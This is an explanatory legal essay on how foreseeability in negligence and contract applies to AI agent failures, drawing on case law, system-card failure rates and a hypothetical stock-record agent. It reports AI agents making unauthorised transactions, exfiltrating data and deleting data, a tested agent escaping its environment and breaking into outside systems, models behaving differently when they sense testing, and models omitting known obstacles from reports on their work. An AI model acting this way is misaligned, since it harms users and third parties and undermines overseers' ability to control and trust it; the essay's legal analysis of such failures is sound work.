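# Legal foreseeability and responsibility for known AI failures

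## What does foreseeable mean in law, and what do AI developers know in advance?

Courts in England and the United States use foreseeability to decide who must pay for a harm, and when a later event excuses someone from a promise. A harm or event is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected something of that kind, even if the defendant did not. For example, if a child runs out from behind an ice-cream van and is hit by a driver who never considered that this might happen, a court will treat the accident as foreseeable because the driver ought to have considered it.

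Companies that build large AI models test them before release, and many publish what they find, including the model's failure modes, which are recognisable ways it goes wrong, such as inventing facts or deleting the wrong file. Defendants in accident cases often argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem. That argument is hard to make for a company that described the problem in writing and reported how often it occurred. But the same document may also have warned the customer, and customers who go ahead after a warning do not always recover their losses.

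### The work foreseeability does

Claims over AI failures rest mainly on contract or tort. In contract, a party is liable for breaking obligations it agreed to take on. A tort is a civil wrong, the breach of an obligation that people owe whether or not they agreed to it. The most important tort here is negligence, in which the claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards them), breached it, and so caused a loss that is not too remote from the breach.

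Foreseeability matters at several of these steps. For example, a firm that rents out ladders can foresee that a rung might break under a customer, or that a falling customer might land on someone in the street, so it can owe a duty of care to both. English courts require foreseeable harm for a duty of care, but they don't treat it as sufficient. In new kinds of cases, they also ask whether the two parties were closely enough connected and whether a duty would be fair. Some American courts instead start from a general duty to avoid causing physical harm and consider foreseeability when deciding whether that duty was breached.

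When courts decide whether a defendant breached a duty of care, they treat foreseeability as a matter of degree. They weigh how likely the harm was, how bad it would be and what it would have cost to prevent. Any ladder may break one day, but a rental company that knows one batch of rungs tends to crack has to do more than a company that knows only that wood ages.

A careless defendant is not liable for every consequence of its carelessness. English lawyers call this limit remoteness, and the nearest American terms are proximate cause and scope of liability. The hirer is liable for the customer's broken ankle, but almost certainly not for further injuries if the customer, slowed by crutches, catches a later train that derails.

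In contract, a court asks which losses the parties would have had in mind, when they made their agreement, as a likely result of a breach. In negligence, the court asks what was foreseeable at the time of the careless act, and a smaller chance of harm is enough. A fact that a supplier learns a week after signing can therefore count against it in negligence without increasing its liability in contract.

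Foreseeability can also prevent a party from being excused from a contract. Under the English doctrine of frustration, a contract ends when a later event makes performance impossible or radically different from what the parties undertook. American law excuses performance under a similar doctrine, impracticability. A party that could have foreseen the event usually struggles to rely on either doctrine, since it could have bargained for protection. Many businesses do so through a force majeure clause, which excuses performance when listed or described events occur. The wording of the clause largely decides whether foreseeability matters.

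### Knowing, and being expected to know

Lawyers separate actual knowledge, what a party knew, from constructive knowledge, what it ought to have known or found out. The English case *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) shows the limits of constructive knowledge. Two men were paralysed after minor operations in 1947. The hospital had stored glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, and the court accepted that phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The men lost their case because nobody in the profession knew in 1947 that this could happen, and Lord Justice Denning refused to look at the accident "with 1954 spectacles". He added that a textbook had described the danger in 1951, and that a hospital that continued the practice after that warning could not complain if it was found negligent.

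So publication can change what a trade ought to know from one year to the next. Special knowledge also raises the standard of care for whoever has it. In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), another English court held that an employer with more than average knowledge of a risk may have to take more than average precautions. A developer that has measured a failure has actual knowledge of it, while customers who never read the developer's published measurement may have only constructive knowledge.

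### Who deals with whom

Few AI liability cases have reached the English courts, so lawyers there rely on an unofficial account of how the existing rules apply. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published a legal statement on liability for unintended AI harms. Six barristers wrote it after a public consultation. The statement is neither legislation nor a judgment, so it does not bind courts, but English judges have adopted earlier UKJT statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts (Legal IT Insider, *AI liability clarified?*, 2026).

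The drafters take their description of the industry from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Tom Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (2026), lists the participants: data providers, foundation model developers, application developers, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties. Whittaker, a solicitor, was in the expert group that advised the drafters.

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model and sells access to an application builder, which turns the model into a booking assistant. A hotel chain buys the assistant and becomes the deployer, the business that puts the model to use. While a receptionist is using it, the assistant cancels a guest's room. The developer has a contract with the application builder, the builder with the hotel, and the hotel with both the receptionist and the guest. Neither the hotel nor the guest has bought anything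 from the developer. If the assistant also reports a passer-by to the police as a guest who left without paying, the passer-by has no contract with any of them.

With some exceptions, only the parties to a contract can sue on it. The guest can claim against the hotel, the hotel against the builder and the builder against the developer, and each claim depends on the terms the two sides agreed. Those terms commonly define the standard of performance and cap what the seller will pay. According to Whittaker, the UKJT expects contract to be the main way of dividing liability within the supply chain, and negligence to be the main basis for claims by people who have no contract.

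Foreseeability matters most where no contract applies. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot know every use that strangers will make of it, and the UKJT thinks such a developer is unlikely, in most circumstances, to be liable for unforeseeable uses. The builder of a narrow application can predict much better what its customers will do, so it is more exposed to liability. The UKJT also treats foreseeability as decisive for harm that an AI system causes by acting autonomously.

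### System cards and failure rates

Developers publish much of what they foresee on their websites. When they release a model, they report its tests, limits and safeguards in a document called a system card. System cards grew out of shorter "model cards", described in *AI System Disclosures* (2024) by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the US president on telecoms policy. A model card gives the model's intended uses, its performance in different settings, and uses that the developer does not intend but can predict. This last category is relevant to negligence. System cards also cover the whole product and the circumstances of its use. NTIA complained that developers chose what to publish and in what form, so readers could not always distinguish "obfuscation from unknowns". The cards have since grown very long, but developers still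 largely choose what to test.

Much of a card consists of evaluations. For each one, testers write a set of tasks and decide which tools, permissions and instructions the model will have, whether the product's usual safeguards will be on, and what counts as a failure. They then run the model many times, have people or another model mark each run, and divide the number of failures by the number of runs to get a failure rate.

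Testers can miss a rare failure unless they run many sessions. If an agent fails on average once in 10,000 sessions, a tester who runs 10,000 sessions has a 37% chance of seeing no failure. The tester would need about 30,000 sessions without a failure to conclude, with the usual 95% confidence, that the true rate is below one in 10,000.

Changing the conditions can shift a failure rate much more than chance does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which gave the model hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulation and watched for attacks on outside targets. The model made such attacks in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

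The same card includes office tasks that are closer to ordinary business use. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplace applications, such as email, project management and sales, and counted the runs that ended in an outcome the user had not authorised. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions telling the model when to stop and ask for approval. Customers get the policy by default.

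| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration (sending data where it should not go) | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The 4.3% rate of unauthorised transactions by GPT-6 Astra with the policy on comes from tests that OpenAI describes as "intentionally adversarial, with ambiguous instructions, similar resources, and complex permissions". OpenAI says that each task still had a safe route to completion. The figure measures failures under those conditions, so it doesn't show how often the model would fail in ordinary office work. A deployer with clear instructions and tight permissions should see far fewer failures.

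The 4.3% figure doesn't measure how much the failures would cost, because an unwanted box of staples and an unwanted lorry each count as one failure. The model may also behave differently in tests than at work. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that ran its own deception tests for the card, found that GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting. Because of this and its limited time, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

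OpenAI also tried to estimate failures in more natural work. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had the new model produce the next step in each, and used a monitor to grade the results for severity. The monitor raised 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063%, or about one task in 1,600). OpenAI treats this rate mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because outside customers do different work.

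The card defines severity 3 as behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. OpenAI had plainly anticipated this behaviour, and had even counted instances of it. Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen, and here the developer could foresee behaviour that a reasonable user likely would not, at least until the user reads the card.

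System cards also go out of date. OpenAI amended the GPT-6 Astra card three times in the month it came out, and on 17 November it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the successor models. According to the summary in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A deployer that moved to the new version in November took on a somewhat different set of known failures, and a court would have to ask which card was current when the harm occurred.

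### The stock-record example

A hypothetical case lets us apply each legal rule to the same facts. A developer sells a retailer an AI agent that edits stock records, the database entries that show how many of each item the retailer has and where. The system card reports that the agent overwrites the wrong record in about one in 10,000 long sessions with editing rights. The retailer uses the agent under those conditions, and one day the agent overwrites the wrong record.

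The rate is realistic. In a September 2026 card covering its model Mythos 5.1, Anthropic put one class of unwanted actions at fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, or one in 10,000. Anthropic found that these actions were aimed at completing the user's task, not at any independent goal. The stock agent was likewise working to complete its task.

The example leaves out complications that real disputes would contain. The two companies have a contract with each other, with no application builder between them. No outsider tampered with the agent. The retailer used it in the same conditions the developer had tested, so the developer cannot make the usual argument that a test in one setting proves little about another.

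Neither side could have known which session would go wrong, but both could have worked out roughly how long it would take for one to do so. A retailer running 200 such sessions a day reaches 10,000 in fifty days, and by then there is about a 63% chance that the agent has overwritten the wrong record at least once. If the developer's customers together run a million sessions a month, the developer should expect about a hundred of these errors a month until it fixes the agent or customers change how they use it.

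## How exactly must a harm be foreseen before someone must pay for it?

The developer of the hypothetical stock agent knows that the agent overwrites the wrong record in about one in 10,000 long sessions. The developer did not know that it would overwrite one retailer's record for garden heaters on a Tuesday in March, or what would follow. Nobody foresees harm in that much detail, so courts must decide how closely the actual harm has to match what a reasonable person would have expected. In negligence cases, English and American courts ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable and disregard most of the details. They have no fixed rule for how broadly to define the kind of harm, and that choice can decide the case.

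### The fire in Sydney Harbour

For forty years English courts applied a harsher rule. In *Re Polemis* (1921), dock workers let a plank fall into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark that lit petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Although nobody could reasonably have expected the spark, the Court of Appeal held the charterers, who had hired the ship, liable because the workers had been careless and the fire was a direct result.

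A case about another fire ended that rule. In October 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour, and it drifted to a timber wharf where a ship-repair firm was welding. The firm's manager stopped the work, made enquiries, concluded that such oil would not burn in the open, and let the welding resume. Two days after the spill, molten metal fell from the wharf onto some floating cotton waste. The waste set fire to the oil, and the wharf burned.

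The trial judge found that the ship's charterers did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that furnace oil would burn when spread on water. He also found that the oil had congealed on the firm's slipways and interfered with their use. The charterers could have foreseen that damage, but it was slight, and the firm claimed nothing for it. Under the old rule, the charterers had to pay for the fire because it resulted directly from their carelessness.

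The case went to the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries. Lawyers know its decision in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961) as *The Wagon Mound*. The judges thought it unjust to make a person liable for every direct consequence of a slight act of carelessness with some trivial foreseeable result. They imagined A and C suffering the same unforeseeable damage from B's carelessness. If A had also suffered some minor foreseeable damage, the old rule would compensate A for everything and C for nothing.

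Their replacement rule, which English courts have since followed, makes a careless person liable only for damage "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". The charterers could foresee fouled slipways but not a fire, so they won. A defendant who could foresee one kind of harm therefore isn't automatically liable for another kind, even when both come from the same careless act.

The new rule can also help claimants. The Privy Council added that a defendant who could have foreseen the intervening events is liable, however indirect the damage. A finding about what was foreseeable applies only to the evidence in that case. When shipowners sued over the same fire in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co*, the Privy Council heard different evidence and treated the fire as a small but foreseeable risk.

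Foreseeing the size of a harm matters much less than foreseeing its kind. In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), molten metal burned a worker's lip, and the burn triggered a cancer that killed him. His employer had to pay for the death, though it could foresee only the burn.

### A lamp, a lid and a boat

Two cases from 1963 show how much depends on the description of the harm. In the first, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it, and went for a tea break. Two boys went in to explore. A lamp fell down the hole, the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and one boy was severely burned. According to the law review note *Remoteness of Damages* (1965), counsel for the Post Office argued that a thirty-foot flame was different in kind from anything one would expect of a small lamp.

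In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords disagreed with the Scottish courts, which had sided with the Post Office. Anyone could foresee that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might get burned, and the boy was burned by one. The explosion was unexpected and made the burns worse, but in the judges' view it did not make them a different kind of harm.

Nine months later the Court of Appeal's *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963) reached the opposite result. A factory worker knocked an asbestos-cement lid into a bath of molten chemicals at about 800°C. No splash hurt anyone, but a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. Tests after the accident showed that great heat made the lid release water, which turned to steam. Nobody in the industry had known this. The injured man argued that a splash was foreseeable and that an eruption was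 just a bigger splash. The court disagreed and treated the eruption as a different kind of accident.

The results in *Doughty* and *Hughes v Lord Advocate* are hard to square if the harm can be described freely. The man in *Doughty* should have won if the harm was "burns from hot liquid thrown out of the bath", and the boy in *Hughes* should have lost if it was "burns from an explosion of paraffin vapour". One way to reconcile the cases is to look at what the defendants knew to be dangerous. The workmen in *Hughes* left a known source of danger unattended, and it did harm in a surprising way. In *Doughty*, the factory believed the lid was safe, and nobody knew about the danger that injured the man.

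A court could compare an AI agent to either the lamp or the lid. If the developer has published the agent's failures, the agent looks much more like the lamp, because it is known to go wrong and a new way of going wrong may not be a new kind of harm. A failure that no test or published research had hinted at would look more like the lid.

In the third case, judges disagreed about the same facts. A rotten boat had lain for over two years on a London council's land beside a block of flats. The Law Gazette reported that the council knew about the boat and planned to remove it but never did. Two boys aged 13 and 14 tried to repair it, propping it up with a car jack and some wood. It fell on the older boy and left him paraplegic.

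The trial judge awarded him £621,710, and the council appealed. In the Court of Appeal's *Regina v London Borough of Sutton, ex parte Jolley* (1998), Lord Woolf described the accident narrowly. He accepted that the boat would attract children, but found it unforeseeable that boys would decide to work underneath it. The House of Lords restored the award in *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council* (2000). It described a broader risk, that children would "meddle with the boat at the risk of some physical injury".

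In *Jolley v Sutton*, the Lords also held that foreseeability does not require a fixed level of probability. The accident was not especially likely, but leaving the boat there benefited no one, and the council should have removed it in any case. Lord Steyn did not think earlier cases settled how far the details of an accident matter, and he wanted courts to examine the facts closely each time. That is sensible, but it makes results difficult to predict, as the changes in the outcome of the boy's case across three courts suggest.

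### Who was at risk, and from what

American courts have argued more about whether foreseeability belongs to the question of duty or of proximate cause. In *Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard helping a passenger on to a train dislodged a package, which turned out to contain fireworks. They exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority of New York's highest court, held that the railway owed her no duty of care because nobody could have foreseen danger to her. Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought that people owe a duty of care to everyone, and that the distance between the careless act and the injury was a question of proximate cause.

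In the US, a judge rules on duty and can end a case at that point, while a jury usually decides breach and proximate cause, so the stage at which foreseeability is considered affects who decides it. Cecil Abungu, a researcher at the University of Cambridge and the Institute for Law and AI, explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026) that courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, but most state courts still do. At the proximate cause stage, juries ask whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk. A claimant can still lose if the type of injury, the chain of events or the person injured was unforeseeable.

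The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which many courts follow. In its Restatement (Third) of Torts, the main test for the scope of liability limits it to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. The test does not use the word "foreseeable". Suppose a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Giving a child a loaded gun is careless because she might shoot someone. The broken toe did not result from that risk, so the hunter doesn't pay for it, although anyone could foresee that a child might drop something heavy.

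This scope-of-risk test gives a court a reason to prefer one description to another, because the court has to ask why the defendant should have behaved differently. It would explain *Doughty* well, because the only known reason to keep the lid out of the bath was the risk of a splash, and the splash hurt nobody. A jury still has to decide how broadly to state the risk, but the test gives it a starting point.

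### Describing the stock-record error

The stock agent overwrites a record and the retailer loses money. English and American courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss, and the retailer would normally sue under its contract, so the example is useful here mainly because it isolates the problem of description. The same event fits all of these descriptions:

| Description of the harm | Could the developer have foreseen it? |
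|---|---|
| The agent replaced the garden-heater record because two product codes differed by one digit | No |
| The agent overwrote the wrong record in a long session with editing rights | Yes, in about one session in 10,000 |
| The agent damaged data that it had permission to change | Yes |
| The software went wrong | Yes, and so could anyone who sells software |

The developer escapes liability only under the first description. That description is too narrow to be fair, because it would make almost every accident unforeseeable. The Post Office's similar argument about vaporised paraffin failed. The last description is too broad, because it would remove the limit on liability altogether. The second is the obvious choice because it describes the risk that gave the developer a reason to take care. It is also the developer's own published category for counting the errors, so the developer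 would struggle to persuade a court that it is too broad.

The case is harder if the error injures someone. Suppose the overwritten record shows a high storage bay as empty, so a forklift driver pushes a pallet into it. The pallet already there falls off the back and crushes a colleague. The developer foresaw the error, but it would argue that lost data and lost sales are like the fouled slipways, and that the injury is like the fire. The injured worker would answer that warehouses use stock records to decide where to put heavy things, so a wrong record can foreseeably hurt somebody.

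The worker has the better argument if the developer sold the agent for warehouses, but a weaker one if the retailer adapted a general office assistant. A failure rate in a system card is strong evidence that the developer foresaw the act, but much weaker evidence that it foresaw the harm, which depends on what the customer does with the output.

### When the system acts on its own

According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the UKJT considered it "highly likely" in its legal statement that a developer or deployer would be liable for harms from an AI system's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much would depend on what the system could do, how autonomous it was, and how closely someone supervised it or should have.

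Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) places the passage in the discussion of causation. A person's free decision to do something harmful may break the chain of causation between an earlier careless act and the harm. An AI system's autonomous act is somewhat like a human decision, but nobody can sue an AI system, so treating its act as a break in the chain could leave the victim with no one to sue. Read in this context, "highly likely" means that autonomy alone will probably not protect a careless developer from liability. A claimant in negligence would still have to prove the carelessness.

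The exception for unforeseeable acts has to be fairly narrow. The drafters define AI as "a technology that is autonomous", and Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* explains that this covers an unpredictable relationship between input and output. If every unpredictable output counted as unforeseeable, the exception would cover nearly everything the drafters call AI. The exception makes sense only if "kind" refers to a class of behaviour, such as deleting data without permission, which can be foreseeable even if nobody could predict the particular deletion.

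Events in July 2026 showed how a type of AI behaviour can become known. *AI liability enters the real world*, by the law firm Penningtons, describes an OpenAI agent that escaped a controlled environment during cybersecurity testing and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also disclosed that models under test had entered outside systems.

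If an outside company had sued over the first of these incidents, whether the harm was foreseeable would have depended on how narrowly it was described. It was a surprise that the agent found that particular route out and attacked that particular company, but researchers had warned for years that an agent might pursue its goal beyond the limits its testers had set. In 2024, a United Nations advisory body wrote of a possible "loss of human control over autonomous agents". A defendant could have replied that such warnings were too general for a laboratory to know which precautions to take, and before July 2026 that reply had some merit.

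The defence that a harm was unforeseeable is much weaker now. *Roe v Minister of Health* showed that the same mistake can be excusable before a danger is published and negligent afterwards. AI laboratories can claim ignorance only briefly. A laboratory has actual knowledge of its own incident as soon as it investigates, and competitors that follow the news ought to know within days. The GPT-6 Astra card even gives rates for such attacks under stated test conditions.

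These incidents happened during tests of hacking skills, so a developer sued over an office agent that broke into a supplier's computer could argue that ordinary use is a different setting with different risks. A court would have to decide whether the setting is part of the kind of event or only part of how it happened. The developer's argument becomes weaker the more the customer's tools and permissions resemble those in the tests.

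### Should developers benefit from unpredictability?

Some legal scholars have long doubted that negligence can deal with systems that work out their own methods. Abungu describes Yavar Bathaee's 2018 argument that AI models find patterns no human can visualise and reach solutions no human would think of. Bathaee reasons that if the people who built a system can't foresee what it will do, a court can hardly expect a reasonable person to foresee it. Abungu includes Weston Kowert's *The Foreseeability of Human Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (2017) among the works that reason this way. Mark Chinen has argued that a system that keeps adapting by itself cuts the link between any human decision and the harm.

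These arguments are strongest when the harm is described narrowly, and much weaker against a developer that has published a failure rate. The older view is still persuasive for behaviour that nobody has tested for, or that appears only after a system has adapted to a customer's data.

Abungu then compares three more recent positions. Gabriel Weil (2024) wants judges to take a broad view of foreseeability when they consider proximate cause, so that a developer is liable if it should have anticipated the general risk, even if it could not have anticipated the specific harm. Maarten Herbosch (2025) reaches a similar result from an economic analysis, and thinks negligence needs only targeted refinements because a court can hold a developer or a user liable where the category of harm was foreseeable. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues (2024) doubt that anyone can yet tell how courts will decide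 which injuries are unforeseeable. *Hughes* and *Doughty* give this doubt some support, since two courts reached opposite results in the same year on facts much simpler than those of AI failures.

Abungu thinks Weil and Herbosch have not fully explained why unpredictability should widen a developer's liability rather than narrow it. Abungu's explanation starts with how engineers define a component by its inputs and outputs and ignore the rest, which computer scientists call abstraction. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, thinks about water, beans and coffee, but not about where the beans come from.

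AI developers make similar choices on a much larger scale. They use huge neural networks because these perform better than decision trees or rule-based programs, which are easier to inspect. When they train a model by reinforcement learning, they specify a reward and let the model find its own way to earn it. On this view, opacity and autonomy result from decisions that developers make for accuracy, efficiency and sales. It would be unfair to let a developer escape liability by citing unpredictability it chose to accept. American courts already shift the burden of proof in some cases where a defendant's conduct has deprived the claimant of evidence.

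Abungu would change the law mainly at the duty stage, where a judge can dismiss a claim before a jury hears it. In states such as Oregon, courts effectively presume that the harm was foreseeable, and Abungu would keep that approach. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but allow policy reasons to defeat it, and Abungu would let them do so only in extraordinary cases, such as those affecting national security. Courts in states such as New York examine the particular facts closely at this stage. Abungu would have them accept, as one broad category, any personal injury that results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of a developer's autonomous agent.

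Abungu describes a hospital whose scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. In a state that examines the facts closely, the developer could argue that nobody would have predicted this particular error, and a judge might end the case there. If the judge considered the broad category of harm instead, the family would get past that stage. They would still have to prove that the developer was careless and that the death was within the scope of the risk. Abungu would leave those questions unchanged because juries already handle them fairly and can consider how the hospital used the agent.

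The proposal covers only personal injury claims against the developers of agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no supervision. It would not cover the retailer's lost data, but it would probably cover the injured warehouse worker's claim.

Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object more generally to removing foreseeability from duty. They argue that doing so asks too much of people, and that liability for unforeseeable harm won't make anyone more careful, since nobody can guard against what they can't anticipate. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, and that a broad duty might encourage developers to build more transparent systems.

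The reply is only partly convincing. Decision trees can't do what customers buy AI agents to do, so most developers are really choosing whether to sell such agents at all. An argument that sellers should bear the risks of a product they know to be unpredictable supports strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness, more than it supports a looser test for negligence. Under the proposal, a developer that loses on duty could also still argue to a jury that the exact failure was unforeseeable. Weil's proposal covers the jury stage, so the two would work better together. Neither reform should matter much for a failure that the developer has already measured and published, since the claimant can point to the system card.

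### What California has changed

California has barred one version of the argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend themselves by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Yiheng Yao of Stanford University, who proposes a way to divide liability for agents' actions in *Acting with AI* (2026), describes the change as a ban on autonomy as a standalone defence. Yao points out that it doesn't determine how to share responsibility among the user, the developer and the design of the system.

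Under the statute, defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The stock agent's developer can't defend itself by showing that the agent edited the record without human input, but it can still try to show that a reasonable developer would not have expected an error of this kind. Its own system card makes that very difficult.

Courts may struggle to separate the two arguments, because evidence that an agent behaves in ways its developer can't predict supports both the forbidden defence and the permitted one. A judge might let the jury hear the evidence but instruct it that autonomy alone is no excuse. The developer would then need to show something more specific, such as that it ran the tests a careful company would have run and found no sign of the problem.

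### When several parties could foresee the same harm

Describing a harm broadly helps an injured person establish a claim, but it often makes the harm foreseeable to everyone involved. Yao accepts that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class and that this helps to show a duty of care, but objects that it doesn't tell a court how to divide fault among several parties. In the warehouse case, the developer published the error rate and the retailer read it, so both could foresee that the agent would one day overwrite the wrong record. Foreseeability therefore gives a court no obvious reason to make one pay more than the other.

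Yao would look instead at the log of the interaction to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He had authorised the agent to contact people, but not to commit him to a large payment. When an agent drifts from any plan the user approved, Yao would borrow from the rules on employees who go off on business of their own, and from strict product liability. When the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, Yao starts from the rules on independent contractors, which consider who controlled the work.

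Courts already have ways to divide a loss. American courts compare the parties' fault, and English courts can order one defendant to contribute to what another has paid. An English court can also reduce the damages of a claimant who was partly at fault. The UKJT's examples, quoted by Pinsent Masons, include a user who ignores warnings or fails to step in when errors first appear. All of these methods require evidence of who did what, which a log can supply. In the warehouse case, it could show whether the retailer had limited the agent to one product line, whether the agent went beyond that limit, and whether anyone at the retailer had seen earlier errors and let it continue.

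## When is a developer liable for releasing a model with a known flaw?

A claimant in negligence has to prove breach, usually by pointing to a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. Proving that the developer knew about the risk is not enough. Product liability law, however, can make the producer of a defective product pay for injuries without proof of carelessness, and a known flaw can then be harder to defend.

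### Small risks

The cricket club in *Bolton v Stone* (1951) knew that batsmen had hit balls out of its ground about six times in thirty years. When one ball struck a woman on the road outside, the House of Lords held that the club was not liable because the chance of hitting anyone was so small that a reasonable club could disregard it.

The Privy Council reached the opposite result, also on a small risk, in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), the shipowners' case over the Sydney Harbour fire. In the first case, the repair firm had a reason not to argue that the fire was foreseeable, because its own welders had kept working above the oil, and in New South Wales at the time a claimant's own carelessness defeated the whole claim. The shipowners did not have this problem, and on their evidence the trial judge found that a ship's officers would have thought the oil very difficult to ignite on water,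 but not impossible.

Lord Reid, writing for the Privy Council, accepted that a reasonable person may neglect a small risk, but only "if he had some valid reason for doing so", such as the considerable expense of removing it. The ship's crew had no valid reason to let the oil escape. Spilling it was an offence and wasted the charterers' oil, and stopping the spill would have cost nothing, so the Privy Council held the charterers liable.

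The developer of the stock agent can't defend itself merely by showing that the error occurs in only one session in 10,000. If changing a default setting would have stopped the errors at no cost, the developer was careless not to change it.

### Putting numbers on the approval step

American judges have a formula for harder cases, in which taking the precaution is a burden. It comes from *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the loss if one happens (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is careless if B is less than P multiplied by L.

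Suppose that each year customers run the stock agent in 10 million long sessions with editing rights. At one error in 10,000 sessions, it makes about 1,000 errors. If the average loss is $400, the errors cost $400,000 a year. The developer could add an approval step, in which a person must approve the agent's changes before it makes them. Suppose this would stop 80% of the errors, or 800 a year, preventing $320,000 of losses.

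A known flaw might cause customers $400,000 in losses a year, of which a preventive step would avoid $320,000. If the step costs $150,000 a year, the developer is careless to omit it, because the avoidable losses are more than twice that amount. If the step costs $500,000, omitting it may not be careless, because prevention would cost more than the errors. The dividing line is $320,000 because the step would not stop the 200 errors that cause the remaining losses.

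Requiring approvals could plausibly cost about $150,000 or $500,000, depending on whether the estimate includes customers' time as well as the developer's $150,000 expense. If each session needs five seconds of someone's attention, 10 million sessions need nearly 14,000 hours, worth about $350,000 at $25 an hour. A court can count this burden on users.

The benefit also depends on the model. In the workplace tests reported in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, the confirmation policy cut unauthorised transactions by about 80% for GPT-5.6 Sol but by only about 37% for GPT-6 Astra, which made far fewer without it. If the approval step stopped only 37% of the stock errors, it would prevent $148,000 of losses, slightly less than the lower estimate of its cost.

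| Precaution | Errors stopped a year | Loss prevented | Cost | Careless to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval step | 800 | $320,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
| Approval step, counting users' time | 800 | $320,000 | $500,000 | Perhaps not |
| Approval step that stops 37% of errors | 370 | $148,000 | $150,000 | Too close to call |
| Automatic restart of long sessions | 500 | $200,000 | $20,000 | Yes |

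The last row adds a different precaution, restarting the agent every hour. According to the system card, the error appears in long sessions, so an engineer might expect restarts to prevent some errors. If hourly restarts stopped half of the errors for $20,000, the developer would be careless to omit them even if the approval step was too expensive. A claimant needs to find only one worthwhile precaution that the developer left out, and a system card that describes when the model fails makes one easier to find.

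The card also gives the developer's own estimate of how likely the harm was. In most accident cases, the claimant has to pay experts to estimate this, and the defendant disputes the result. The claimant would still need the number of sessions, which the developer's logs should show, and the average loss, which the developer may be able to estimate from customers' complaints. The published rate is less useful to a claimant who used the agent in conditions very different from the test conditions.

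An average based on routine losses can hide rare, serious harm. Suppose that about once a year a wrong record leads to a warehouse injury costing $500,000, which raises the yearly loss from $400,000 to $900,000. An approval step that stops 80% of errors would then prevent an average of $720,000 in losses a year, so the version that costs $500,000 would be worth adding. A developer that counted only routine losses would wrongly reject it.

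The claimant must prove both that the developer was careless to omit the step and that the step would probably have prevented the claimant's own loss. A retailer can prove the second point if the step stops 80% of errors of the kind it suffered. If the step stops only 37%, the retailer would need more specific evidence, such as a log showing that anyone asked to approve the change would have spotted the mistake. A developer could therefore be careless towards its customers as a group and still defeat most of their individual claims.

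English judges weigh the same factors without an equation, and they also consider how useful the activity is. Under the Compensation Act 2006, they may consider whether requiring a precaution would discourage a desirable activity. This weighing also matters in contract, because under English law most business contracts for services include an implied promise to use reasonable care, unless the parties validly agree otherwise.

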